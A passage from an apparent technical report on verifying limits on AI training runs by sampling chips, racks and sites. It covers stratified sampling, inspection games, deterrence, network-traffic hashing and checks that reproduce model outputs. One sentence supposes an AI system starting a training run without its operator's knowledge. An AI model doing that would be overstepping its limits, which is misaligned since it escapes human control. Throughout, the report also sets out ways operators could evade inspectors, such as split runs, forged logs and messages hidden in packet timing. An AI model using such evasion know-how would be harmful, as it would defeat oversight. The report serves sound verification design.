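| 10^26 FLOP | 15,300 | 15 | 38,200 | 38 |

Shavit's scenario of 10 million faster chips is equivalent to 30 million H100s. He expected reaching that total to take several more years of progress, and the world probably passed it around the middle of 2026. If the limit stays at 10^25 FLOP, the number of inspectors has to grow as fast as the stock of chips. If governments instead raise the limit in step with the largest training runs, the sample can stay roughly constant, which is why Shavit expects runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few samples.

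Inspections on this scale would disrupt little legitimate work. Baker roughly assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At that rate, 20 million chips would lose about 0.2% of their annual capacity to 153,000 inspections. With a limit of 10^24, the loss would be about 2%.

The sample size is proportional to the estimated stock of chips, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips delivered by five large designers, including some that are not yet running, and does not subtract retired chips. Most of its ranges for individual estimates extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate.

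The speed of training affects the sample size as much. Shavit is deliberately cautious in assuming that a run uses every operation a chip can perform, which minimises the number of chips to find. At 40% use, a 10^25 run needs two and a half times as many chips, and the sample falls from 153,000 to about 61,000. But his figure of 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit numbers. Chips can usually perform about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, so a run that used them at full speed would need half as many chips, and the sample would double to about 306,000. The MIRI draft assumes 8-bit training at half speed, which returns the sample to about 153,000.

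A published revision or rebuttal of Shavit's numbers is hard to find, but newer proposals set lower thresholds than he had in mind. At the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the formula gives about 153 million inspections a year, or more than seven per chip for a stock of 20 million. At that rate, sampling no longer has an advantage over the continuous monitoring favored in the draft.

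Restrictions on research would be even harder to check by sampling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers made about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Inspectors would need to check a quarter of 20 million chips to have a 90% chance of including at least one of a particular eight. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable and lists 28 other ways to verify research restrictions or support compliance with them, including whistleblower protection and automated code review.

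### Several operators and unequal chips

All these numbers depend on inspectors sampling from one register of everyone's chips. If they audit operators separately, several operators could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Suppose inspectors audit one company with a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a run that uses only that company's chips. If the run is instead split equally among five companies of the same size, that audit has only about a 37% chance of detecting it. Shavit worries particularly about governments that force companies to take part.

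His remedy is to treat all operators as one, which he says would require many more samples and would probably be feasible only for the largest runs. But the sample is larger only in comparison with an audit of a single operator. Because sample size is proportional to the number of chips, one global sample is no larger than separate audits of every operator combined. Auditing all five companies at the same rate restores the 90%. The difficulty is getting access to all of them, which is more a political problem than a statistical one.

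A common register is conceivable because ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Auditing Google's 5 million H100-equivalents alone for a 10^25 FLOP training run would take about 38,000 samples a year.

But developers do not always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A developer could therefore spread a run over several owners' chips without any of the owners conspiring. Splitting a run across distant sites slows it down, but Harack, Trager and colleagues assume as a precaution in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will learn to do it with little loss. If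 so, inspectors would have to include small data centres as well as large ones.

The formula also treats all chips as equal, but the chips in use vary widely in computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimates imply that NVIDIA's H20 has about 0.15 times the capacity of an H100, and AMD's MI300X about 1.3 times. The sales Epoch AI lists for the first quarter of 2024 total about 1.75 million chips with the combined capacity of 925,000 H100s. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 made up 32% of those chips but 60% of the capacity.

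If inspectors gave each of these chips the same chance of selection, they would spend two-thirds of their effort on models other than the H100. Catching a run on H100s would then take nearly twice as many draws as the formula predicts from total capacity. Inspectors can correct this by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed, so that the operator gains nothing by choosing the fastest chips.

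### Forged records and exempted chips

The calculation also assumes that every sampled chip with a snapshot will reveal the run, so an operator who could reliably forge records would escape detection however many chips were sampled. Shavit acknowledges this weakness. His scheme builds on "proof of learning", a technique developers can use to show that they trained a particular model, and other researchers have already fooled it. An operator hiding a prohibited run would have further advantages, because he knows the true training record and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the run itself.

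An operator could more easily cheat by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. Operators could also commit to their data and settings before training starts, although this does not suit methods that generate data during training. Shavit leaves a provably secure check of training records as an open problem. Whether the chips could keep trustworthy logs is a separate engineering question. Baker would add video surveillance of chips in data centres, in storage and in transit to catch anyone tampering with them.

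Exemptions could invalidate the calculation even if the logs are perfect. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such jobs from training. He would also like to spare schools and small research groups the burden of compliance. Until someone solves this problem, he says, some chips must run without logging, and the guarantee covers only the rest.

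An exemption for just 1% of 20 million chips would cover 200,000 chips. At Shavit's assumed speed, a 10^25 FLOP run needs about 3,860 chips for 30 days, so the exempted chips could perform about 50 such runs at once. Checking more of the other 99% would not detect these runs. Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempted chips so that they cannot work together on a large run, but he leaves open how inspectors could confirm afterwards how the chips were connected.

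Older chips can escape inspection even if governments don't intend to exempt them. In 2023, Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. He expected these chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them. But if governments delay requiring the security features, the chips sold in the meantime add to this unmonitored stock. The smallest run that sampling can reliably catch then depends on how many old chips an operator can gather in working order.

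## Sites of unequal size and an operator who chooses where to hide

The calculations so far assume that inspectors draw chips or racks one at a time from a single list. But inspectors have to travel, so they would probably choose sites first and then racks within them. Sites differ in size far more than racks do. The operator also knows which sites are large, which are remote and which the inspectors visited last month, and can use this knowledge to decide where to hide a prohibited run.

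### Counting sites or counting chips

Suppose a register lists 2,000 sites with 3.35 million chips between them: 20 large sites with 100,000 chips each, 180 medium sites with 5,000 each, and 1,800 small sites with 250 each. The large sites are 1% of the list but hold 60% of the chips, while the small sites are 90% of the list and hold 13%. Suppose also that the threshold capacity is 10,000 chips, close to the 9,650 needed for a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP.

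If inspectors visit 300 sites drawn at random from the whole list and find nothing wrong, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 18 non-compliant sites, or 0.9% of the list. Eighteen small sites hold 4,500 chips, less than half of what a prohibited run needs, while eighteen large sites hold 1.8 million. Eighteen sites could therefore hold anywhere from 0.1% to 54% of the world's capacity. The inspectors know which sites they visited, but this narrows the range only a little because a sample of 300 includes just three large sites on average.

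The sample is also unlikely to catch a single run. An operator needs only a tenth of one large site for the run, and 300 visits have a 15% chance of including that site. Inspectors would have to visit 1,900 sites to raise the chance to 95%, and most of those would be too small to hold the run on their own.

### Sampling by size

The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which ASTM (2013), a standards organisation, defines as dividing the population into subsets that do not overlap and drawing an independent sample from each. Each subset is a stratum. The inspectorate works out the smallest number of sites in each stratum that could hold the threshold capacity, then uses that number as D in the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/D)). With β at 5%, the results are:

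| Stratum | Sites | Chips per site | Fewest sites that hold 10,000 chips | Sites to visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 100,000 | 1 | 19 |
| Medium | 180 | 5,000 | 2 | 140 |
| Small | 1,800 | 250 | 40 | 130 |

The total is 289 visits, slightly fewer than the 300 that gave a 15% chance of catching a run at a large site. The chance is now 95% in every stratum, assuming a visit always reveals a run. Inspectors visit nearly all the large sites, about three-quarters of the medium ones and 7% of the small ones.

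This works only if the sites within a stratum are alike. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the formula commonly used at the IAEA assumes that all items in a stratum weigh the same, which is rarely exactly true. If one of the "medium" sites had 10,000 chips, the operator could put the whole run there, and inspectors who visited 140 of the 180 sites would catch it only 78% of the time. The inspectorate should therefore set D by the largest site in a stratum rather than the average one, or move the exceptions into a separate stratum.

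Another remedy is to sample in proportion to capacity, so that a site with twice as many chips is twice as likely to be picked at each draw. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample individual euros in an account instead of invoices. For chips, the simplest method is to draw racks at random from a list of all 46,500 and visit the sites that hold them. The threshold capacity of 10,000 chips fills 139 racks, so inspectors need to draw 992 racks for a 95% chance of detection. On average, these will be spread over all 20 large sites, about 140 medium ones and 130 small ones, which is almost the same itinerary as under stratification.

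The two methods agree because both are less likely to leave out a site the larger its capacity. The advantage of drawing racks is that the resulting bound applies directly to capacity. If all 992 racks pass, inspectors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 139 racks, or 0.3% of the total, are non-compliant. Stratification is more useful if different kinds of sites need different checks, or if the register lists sites reliably but not their racks.

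### A run split between strata

An operator might try to avoid detection by taking some capacity from each stratum, so that no stratum contains a full violation. The IAEA manual for inspectors states that this does not help, and the proof is short.

Let M be the threshold capacity and x the number of chips at each site in a stratum of N sites. Inspectors visit N(1 − β^(x/M)) of these sites, so any one of them escapes a visit with probability β^(x/M). If the operator takes m chips from this stratum by using whole sites, he needs m/x of them. They all escape with probability:

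(β^(x/M))^(m/x) = β^(m/M)

The term for each stratum no longer depends on the size of its sites. Because inspectors draw the samples independently, the chance that the whole run escapes is the product of the terms for all the strata. The exponents add up to the total number of chips used divided by M. For a run of exactly the threshold size, this sum is 1 and the product is β. For example, a run that uses one medium site and 20 small ones has about a 22% chance of escaping in each stratum, and so about a 5% chance of escaping in both.

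Rounding can invalidate this result. Suppose the medium sites had 6,000 chips each. A run confined to that stratum would still need two sites, so an inspectorate that sets D at 2 would still make 140 visits there. But the operator could use one medium site and put the other 4,000 chips in 16 small sites, which would lower the chance of detection from 95% to 93%. If the inspectorate used the exact ratio x/M (0.6 here) instead of one half, it would make 151 visits to medium sites and restore the 95% chance.

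The loss can be larger in nuclear inspections, where the operator can also choose how much material to remove from each item and the instruments are imprecise. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an invented enrichment plant with cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. To cheat, the operator needs 75 kg of uranium-235, but each enriched cylinder holds only 60 kg. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so if the operator empties two, there is about a 17% chance that inspectors measure at least one of them. The best plan the calculation found for the operator takes 59.8 kg from a single enriched cylinder and the rest from the depleted stock, with an 11.2% chance of detection.

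Inspectors have usually calculated the detection probability for each stratum separately. Bevill and colleagues point out that the worst split of a diversion across strata is at least as hard to detect as the worst single-stratum diversion, which is itself one of the possible splits. They search for the worst split by dividing the possible amounts into small steps and trying every combination, which took 810,000 evaluations and 15 seconds in the example. A faster method merges the strata two at a time and discards any combination that obtains no more material than another but carries a greater risk of discovery. An inspectorate for chips could run the same search before settling its sample sizes.

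### From sites to racks

The analysis so far assumes that a visit to a site always reveals the run. A large site, however, would have about 1,390 racks, and the run would use only 139 of them. If inspectors check 30 racks at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one that the run uses.

This is two-stage sampling, in which inspectors first draw sites and then racks within them. The overall chance of detection is the product of the chances at each stage. If inspectors visit 19 of the 20 large sites and check 30 racks at each, they have a 95% chance of reaching the right site and a 95% chance of finding the run once there, which gives about 90% overall. The easiest way to raise this to 95% is to visit the twentieth site as well.

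At smaller sites, checking one rack per site would be enough if the operator always filled whole sites, but he could instead use a few racks at each of many sites. Suppose a run takes a tenth of the racks at each of 20 medium sites. If inspectors visit 140 of the 180 medium sites and check one rack at each, they have only about an 80% chance of catching the run. Checking two racks at each raises the chance to 96%. Two racks are also enough at the small sites. The whole plan involves 290 visits and 1,140 rack inspections, compared with 992 rack inspections if racks are drawn individually from the full list.

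In return for the extra inspections, the inspectorate doesn't need an accurate worldwide list of racks in advance, because inspectors can select the racks from the operator's floor plan after they arrive.

### When neighbouring racks resemble each other

An inspectorate with a small budget may prefer to visit a few sites and check many racks at each. It would learn less than if it checked the same number of racks across more sites, because racks in one building have the same owner and staff, often work on the same job, and so usually resemble each other.

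Statisticians measure this resemblance with an intra-site correlation, ρ. It is zero if inspectors learn nothing about a rack's neighbours by checking it, and one if the racks at each site are either all compliant or all non-compliant. A common way to approximate the equivalent number of independent racks is to divide the number checked by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number checked at each site. If inspectors check 30 racks at each of ten sites and ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 9.7, so the 300 racks are equivalent to about 31 independent ones. If all 300 pass, the upper bound on the non-compliant share is about 9%, compared with 1% if the racks were independent.

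The shortcut is rough, because it describes how much an estimated share varies from sample to sample, while the bound after a clean sample depends on the chance of finding nothing. Plant inspectors also deal with clustering, since pests clump together, especially when growers pack a crop straight after harvest. EPPO's *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), a standard from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization, recommends the beta-binomial model when inspectors expect clumping. The model lets the infested share vary from batch to batch according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one.

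Let f be the average non-compliant share and θ the degree of clumping, which equals ρ/(1 − ρ). If the first j racks at a site are clean, the next one is clean with probability:

(1 − f + jθ)/(1 + jθ)

Multiplying these fractions for j = 0 to k − 1 gives the chance that all k racks at a site are clean, and raising the product to the power of the number of sites gives the chance for the whole sample. If f is small, the result for s sites is approximately (1 + kθ)^(−sf/θ). (The standard prints a minus sign in one version of this approximation and the correct plus sign in the next.)

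With ρ = 0.3, θ is about 0.43. If 5% of all racks are non-compliant, the first rack inspectors check at a site has a 5% chance of being non-compliant. After ten clean racks, the chance for the next one is below 1%, so checking more racks at that site reveals little. For ten sites with 30 clean racks each, the full beta-binomial formula gives an upper bound of about 4.5%, which is half the shortcut's figure but more than four times the bound for independent racks.

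Inspectors can use the same formula to choose between visiting more sites and checking more racks at each one. For a 95% chance of detecting a 1% share, they need to visit about 46 sites if they check 30 racks at each, or 1,380 racks in total. If they check ten racks per site, they need 70 sites but only 700 racks. If they check one rack per site, they need about 300 sites.

The beta-binomial model describes pests that cluster naturally, though, whereas an operator can deliberately concentrate violations at a few sites. If he fills those sites completely and leaves the rest clean, ρ is one. Ten clean sites then count as ten observations, however many racks inspectors checked at each, and the bound is 26%. An inspectorate that expects deliberate concealment should therefore base its plan on the number of sites the operator needs, as the stratified design does, rather than on a correlation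 estimated from past inspections of honest operators.

EPPO also warns against "tailgate inspection", in which inspectors examine only the goods they can easily reach, but it advises them to look where a quarantine pest is most likely to be, such as in wet patches on bags of potatoes. Inspectors of data centres could likewise make extra visits to sites with unexplained power use. They would still have to keep the random sample at full size, because an operator, unlike a pest, can learn what looks suspicious and avoid it.

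### The operator's choice

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys a branch of game theory that grew out of the arms-control problems of the 1960s. An inspection game has an inspectorate with limited resources and an operator who may gain by breaking a rule, and each chooses a strategy knowing that the other is doing the same. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control, where faults are accidental and nobody tries to hide them.

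When sites differ in size, the operator will hide in the stratum where detection is least likely. Suppose the inspectorate saves effort by ignoring small sites and making 159 visits to the other two strata. It could truthfully advertise that it covers strata holding 87% of all chips, but an operator with access to 40 small sites could use them with no chance of being caught. Suppose instead that the inspectorate makes all 289 visits but moves 40 of them from medium to small sites. The chance of detecting a run at small sites rises to 98%, but at medium sites it falls to 80%, so the operator would choose medium sites.

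The best plan therefore makes the detection probability the same everywhere. If the inspectorate can make only 150 visits, 14 should go to large sites, 82 to medium ones and 54 to small ones, which gives about a 70% chance of detection in each stratum.

The IAEA manual reaches the same conclusion by comparing its ordinary sample sizes with those from a game in which the inspectorate minimises the operator's best chance of escaping detection. In its example of a fuel plant, the game gives samples of 479 and 477 items in the two largest strata, and the ordinary formula gives 470 and 475. The manual also shows that differences in the cost of inspecting different strata do not change the sample sizes once M and β are fixed. Visiting remote sites less often because they are expensive to reach would make them the obvious place for a prohibited run.

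Equal detection probabilities are right only if the operator gains equally from cheating in every stratum. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reports that inspectors should put more effort into strata where violations are more profitable, and that violations will also concentrate there. A site with newer chips or better network links might therefore justify more visits. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) addresses the same question between countries. It treats each inspected state as a separate player and looks for a division of inspections that deters all of them. Under a treaty based on this approach, inspectors might inspect one member more heavily because that member has more to gain from cheating, and it would probably resent this.

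Inspectors sometimes do better to concentrate their effort than to spread it. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers two inspected parties and an inspectorate that may miss violations. If each additional unit of effort adds less to the detection probability than the last, the inspectorate should divide its effort between the parties. If each adds more, it should choose one party at random and concentrate on it. Sampling racks normally fits the first case, because later racks partly duplicate the evidence from earlier ones. Searching a large campus for a hidden hall may fit the second. Two inspectors might find nothing in a day, while 20 could cover the whole campus, so the inspectorate would do better to send all 20 to one campus chosen at random than to send two to each of ten.

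### When the risk of discovery is enough

Inspections may prevent a violation even if they would probably have missed it. Avenhaus gives the condition for this. Let G be what the operator gains from an undetected violation and L what he loses if inspectors catch him, both measured against obeying the rule. Cheating brings G with probability β and costs L with probability 1 − β, so it does not pay on average if:

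β < L/(L + G)

If the loss equals the gain, the detection probability must be above 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, anything above 10% is enough. If the gain is 19 times the loss, inspectors need more than 95%.

In the example with 46,500 racks, a 10% chance of catching a 139-rack run takes only 36 rack inspections, compared with 992 for a 95% chance. This difference makes sparse sampling look most attractive. An operator who cannot tolerate being caught even once, whom computer scientists call a covert adversary, has to escape every inspection, and the risk accumulates over repeated runs. An operator who needs ten prohibited runs and faces a 10% chance of discovery in each has a 65% chance of being caught at some point.

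This argument met scepticism long before anyone applied it to AI chips. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, attacked the verification standards of the SALT arms talks. It said officials had justified lax verification by assuming that the mere possibility of detection deterred violations, and that violating so important a treaty would be irrational. The think tank was campaigning for stricter terms with the Soviet Union, but the inequality supports its objection. A possibility of detection is not enough on its own, because the probability needed to deter violations depends on G and L, and a government that sees a treaty as an obstacle may value both very differently from the other side.

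Both quantities are especially hard to estimate for AI. A company that could be prosecuted and lose its licence and customers has a large L, and it may gain relatively little from one extra training run. A state that expects a prohibited run to give it a decisive military lead has a very large G. It may also doubt that the other parties would impose serious penalties, especially if they depend on it for trade or chips. Even a 95% chance of detection might not deter such a state. Sparse sampling is therefore more convincing as a deterrent for companies under a functioning legal system than as the main safeguard between rival powers.

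False alarms weaken deterrence further because they also harm honest operators. In Avenhaus's model, if an operator loses F from a false alarm, which happens with probability α, the condition becomes β < (L − αF)/(L + G). Suppose L is nine times G, F is a twentieth of L, and 89% of inspection rounds produce a false alarm, as in the earlier example of forgotten paperwork. The detection probability then has to exceed 14% instead of 10%. An operator may also hope that inspectors who have dismissed many innocent anomalies will dismiss his as well. If only half of the true discoveries are upheld in the dispute that follows, inspectors need to make twice as many for the same effect.

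An operator who can buy the same monitoring equipment can also privately test ways to evade it and attempt only those that work reliably. The detection probability in the formula should then be the probability of detecting his best method, which the inspectorate may not know. The calculation also assumes that whoever starts the run cares about the penalty. If an AI system started a run without its operator's knowledge, a threat to fine the operator might not deter it.

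If inspections are costly and the inspectorate believes the operator is honest, it will be tempted to skip them, and an operator who expects this will be tempted to cheat. When the model includes false alarms, Avenhaus finds no stable outcome in which the operator always complies, unless the inspectorate can commit to a strategy in advance. Game theorists call this commitment inspector leadership. If the operator believes the announced strategy, its best response is to comply. A treaty could achieve this by fixing the sampling rate and guaranteeing the budget. The operator should know how likely an inspection is, but not where it will happen.

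Avenhaus applies such a calculation to ticket inspections on Munich's transport system. The best rate of checks is the fare divided by the fine for travelling without a ticket, because dodging the fare then saves nothing on average. He says Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking.

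### Notice, counting and movement

Operators of data centres could recognise inspectors even more easily, since they would have to let them in. Detection depends on how much time passes between the operator learning which site the inspectors have chosen and the inspectors seeing its racks and records. If he needs two days to stop a run and remove the evidence, and the treaty gives him three days' notice, the check sensitivity at that site may fall almost to zero. Visiting more sites with the same notice would not help. Inspectors can shorten this time for some of the evidence by announcing which racks they have drawn only once they are in the hall.

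An operator can also count visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a model in which an inspector distributes a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods, and the inspected party sees each one. If the inspector can commit to a strategy, the inspected party behaves legally as long as inspections remain, but nothing deters it once they run out. If a treaty allowed 12 visits a year to an operator and the twelfth took place in October, the operator would have two months for a 30-day run. An independent draw every month, with no annual quota, removes this opportunity but makes the inspectorate's costs less predictable.

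The operator could also move the run between sites. The plan for large sites, which is to visit 19 of 20, has a 95% chance of detecting the run only if it stays in one place until the inspectors have finished. If they visit sites one at a time, never return to a site, and can recognise a run only while it is in progress, the operator could move the run after the first visit to the site they have just left. Only the first visit could then detect the run, with a 5% chance. If the inspectors instead drew each visit afresh from all 20 sites, 19 visits would give a 62% chance of detection, and they would need 59 visits to reach 95%. With enough teams to visit 19 sites on the same day, the original 95% would hold.

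How much this matters depends on the evidence inspectors use. Moving a run to other chips does not erase records already saved on the first set, so Shavit's snapshots would still be there when inspectors arrived. Power readings and network traffic show only what is happening at the time, unless someone has stored them securely. Physical transfers are the greater concern when inspectors check whether chips are in their declared place, because an operator could use the same chips to fill gaps at two sites. The inspectorate could freeze transfers during each round or complete the round quickly. It could also read some records remotely, without the operator knowing when. Avenhaus and Krieger treat inspections that the operator cannot observe as a separate class of game, because the operator can no longer react to what the inspectors have just done.

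The timing of discovery also affects deterrence. The IAEA's aim, which Avenhaus and Krieger quote, is to deter violations "by the risk of early detection". *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time, the longest period within which inspectors must discover a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. For a training run, this period probably ends when the operator has a finished model that he can copy and hide. If inspectors catch him later, he suffers the loss L but keeps the gain G. To deter him, the detection probability must then exceed G/L, instead of G/(L + G) for early discovery. If the loss is nine times the gain, the required probability rises only from 10% to 11%. If the two are equal, it rises from 50% to 100%, and if the gain is larger than the loss, late inspections cannot deter him.

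### Training spread over many small sites

Spreading a run over 40 small sites requires the ability to train one model on chips in many places, which Harack, Trager and colleagues assume developers will learn to do. Developers with access to a very large site have less reason to accept this complication, but they might do so to evade inspectors.

Spreading a run across many small registered sites does little to increase the number of visits inspectors need. When sites are much smaller than the threshold capacity M, the number of visits for 95% detection is about three times the total number of chips in the stratum divided by M, regardless of the number of sites. The small sites in the example hold 450,000 chips, or 45 times the threshold, and need about 130 visits. If the same chips were in 28,125 clusters of 16, an operator would have to use 625 clusters for the run, and inspectors would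 need about 135 visits.

Spreading may even help the inspectors. If coordination over long distances makes the run less efficient, the operator has to use more sites. If he loses 20% and makes it up with additional chips, he needs 50 small sites instead of 40, and inspectors making 130 visits catch him about 98% of the time. They would also find three or four of the 50 sites on average, and the same unexplained activity at several sites is much harder to dismiss as an innocent mistake than a single anomaly. Inspectors who find one site can also trace its connections to the others.

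The main drawback is that the inspectorate can no longer ignore small sites. If a run has to fit in one building, only the 20 large sites in the example can hold it, and inspectors can visit them all. If developers can split a run across sites, the other 1,980 could also hide part of it, and the programme grows from 20 visits to 290. Many of the new visits would be to universities, hospitals or small companies that have never dealt with an inspector. Travel and access might then limit the inspectorate more than the number of racks does.

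Small clusters are also the easiest to leave off the register. The MIRI draft does not require registration for an isolated cluster with a capacity of 16 H100s or less, and 625 such clusters would together reach the threshold of 10,000 chips. If their owners linked them for a single run, they would count as one cluster under the draft and lose the exemption. But inspectors sampling from the register could not select any of them, because the owners had no duty to declare them before they were linked. The inspectors would first have to detect the connection or find the chips through sales records.

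## Simulations and hardware trials

Nuclear inspectors have tested the sampling formulas more thoroughly than anyone has tested a method for checking a rack of AI chips. Their studies largely support the formulas, as long as the items in a stratum are alike. There is much less evidence on whether inspectors would recognise a non-compliant rack in their sample.

### Tests of the formulas

Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* compares the IAEA's approximate sample size with one based on the exact probability of missing every defective item. The exact sample was zero to three items smaller in all the cases that matter for nuclear safeguards. They recommend the exact version where samples are expensive. A difference of three is negligible for an inspectorate that checks 2,210 racks a month.

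Lee and colleagues argued that the IAEA's method calls for too many samples, and tested this using past inspection data from a plant that makes nuclear fuel. The method overestimated both the total number of samples and the number needed for the more precise measurements. The IAEA uses more than one formula. For cases where an operator empties whole containers, it uses n = N(1 − β^(1/D)). For cases where the operator takes only part of the material from each container, it uses a binomial formula, which overestimates the sample size in small strata.

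For example, suppose that five of 100 containers are defective. For a 95% chance of detection, the exact calculation gives a sample of 45, the IAEA's formula for emptied containers gives 46, and the binomial formula gives 59. For the stratum of 180 medium-sized sites in the earlier example, the binomial formula gives 269 visits, which is more than the number of sites.

Lee and colleagues corrected only this overestimate. The method they tested still assumes that all items in a stratum are alike and that the operator takes the same amount from each. They planned to use simulations to test other patterns of diversion.

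### Racks of unequal capacity

The IAEA assumes that all items in a stratum have the same mass, which it takes from the average in the operator's own declarations. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines this assumption with a model in which mass varies randomly from item to item. The operator in the model empties as few items as possible. Because mass varies, so do the number of items he needs to empty and the sample size required to catch him. The study therefore evaluates the expected sample size and the detection probability expected from a sample of that size.

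The same variation in racks would make a sample size based on the average rack too small. If rack capacity is normally distributed with a mean of 72 H100-equivalents and a standard deviation of 10%, the largest of 100,000 racks hold about a third more than the average. An operator who could choose among all of them would use the largest, so he would need about 100 racks for the 30-day run instead of 134. Inspecting 2,210 racks would then catch him 89% of the time instead of 95%, and restoring 95% would take about 2,950 inspections.

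Chips of different generations would produce larger differences in capacity between racks. If a few hundred racks had twice the average capacity, 67 of them would be enough for the run, and the chance of detection would fall to 78%. As with sites, inspectors can correct for this by making a rack's chance of selection proportional to its capacity.

An operator can also use only some of the chips in each rack. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, a 2021 study by researchers at the IAEA, two American national laboratories and a university, addresses the nuclear equivalent, the removal of part of the material from each item. The researchers simulated typical inspections and estimated the detection probability in each stratum as the diverted amount rose from zero to twice the quantity the IAEA aims to detect. Their simulation first reproduced the results of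 the agency's models. They then let the missing amount differ from item to item, and found that measurements meant to catch partial removal performed in complicated ways.

They also questioned the usual assumption that instrument errors follow a bell curve. They removed plates one at a time from reactor fuel elements, measured what remained with an HM-5, which checks uranium enrichment, and used the measured response in the simulation. An inspectorate for chips could run the same experiment by assigning a growing share of a rack to an undeclared job and recording how often inspectors notice.

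The shape of that curve could matter more than the choice of formula. An operator might use half the chips in each of 268 racks instead of all the chips in 134. If inspectors recognise a half-used rack half the time, a sample of 2,210 racks still gives about a 95% chance of detection, because there are twice as many racks to find. If they recognise it only a fifth of the time, the chance falls to about 70%.

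### Recording everything and checking a sample

Shavit's snapshots would use firmware on the chips to record what a rack has computed. A newer approach attaches recording devices to the network of an existing data centre. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes the process:

1. A network tap copies all traffic between a group of servers and the outside world, for instance by splitting the light in an optical fibre. It computes hashes of the traffic without interpreting the content.
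2. The inspectorate receives the hashes but not the data. The operator sees the same hashes through another splitter and recomputes them, to make sure that the tap is not leaking secrets.
3. The operator stores the data and writes a manifest, which states what job each set of hashes belongs to.
4. At any later time, inspectors can select hashes at random. The operator must then supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the facility.
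5. Computers belonging to each side check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared computation and compare the output with the record.
6. The computers must agree on a verdict before any result leaves the facility. If they find nothing wrong, the result need not reveal anything except which hashes they checked.

The operator commits to the records before the sample is drawn, so they cannot be rewritten to suit it. Inspectors can also re-examine old records with better software, so someone hiding a run has to guard against detection methods developed later.

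Inspectors have to sample records by rack and hour, not by volume of traffic. Chips training a model mostly exchange data with one another, while chips serving customers constantly send answers out of the data centre. Suppose a 30-day training run uses 0.134% of all rack-hours but produces only 0.001% of the outside traffic. A sample of 2,235 rack-hours has a 95% chance of including part of the run, compared with about 2% for the same number of draws from the traffic.

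*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for the recording device, intended for clusters of 100,000 chips or more. An operator could try to hide messages in the timing of data packets or in unused header fields, so the device changes the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers to which both sides contribute. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration model. The design assumes that guards or sensors prevent anyone from running a cable around the device. A separate system would have to repeat the computations.

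### How closely a computation can be repeated

Repeating a computation on AI chips does not always give the same answer. The order in which a chip adds numbers affects rounding, and that order depends on the hardware, the software and how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

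Their own method allows for this noise. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice. If the operator and the inspectorate run the same model with the same random seed, their copies should nearly always produce the same token. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where the tokens differ, the method measures how much higher the inspectorate's copy scored its own token than the operator's, then averages these gaps over many tokens. A small average gap suggests rounding, and a large one suggests that the operator ran something else.

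The researchers tested the method by changing how a model ran, for example by storing its weights with only four bits each so that it needed fewer resources to run. With 300 tokens, the method separated altered from faithful output with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A variant that compares the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens. But that variant shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so an operator could submit text from elsewhere and still pass.

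The method worked less well when the two sides used different chips. The researchers pooled honest results from NVIDIA A100 and H200 chips to decide how much variation to accept. For the smaller of two models, a few thousand tokens were still enough to detect every change in this test. For the larger one, the variation among honest results partly hid a small change in the randomness setting. An inspectorate that wants to accept many kinds of hardware has to allow more variation, which makes cheating harder to detect.

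In these tests, the researchers measured performance with false alarms limited to 1% of honest batches. At that rate, checking one batch from each of 2,210 racks would produce about 22 false alarms. If inspectors flagged a rack only after three batches in a row failed, and the errors were independent, they would flag only one honest rack in a million. But a difference between chip types affects every batch from a rack, so repetition would help less than this suggests.

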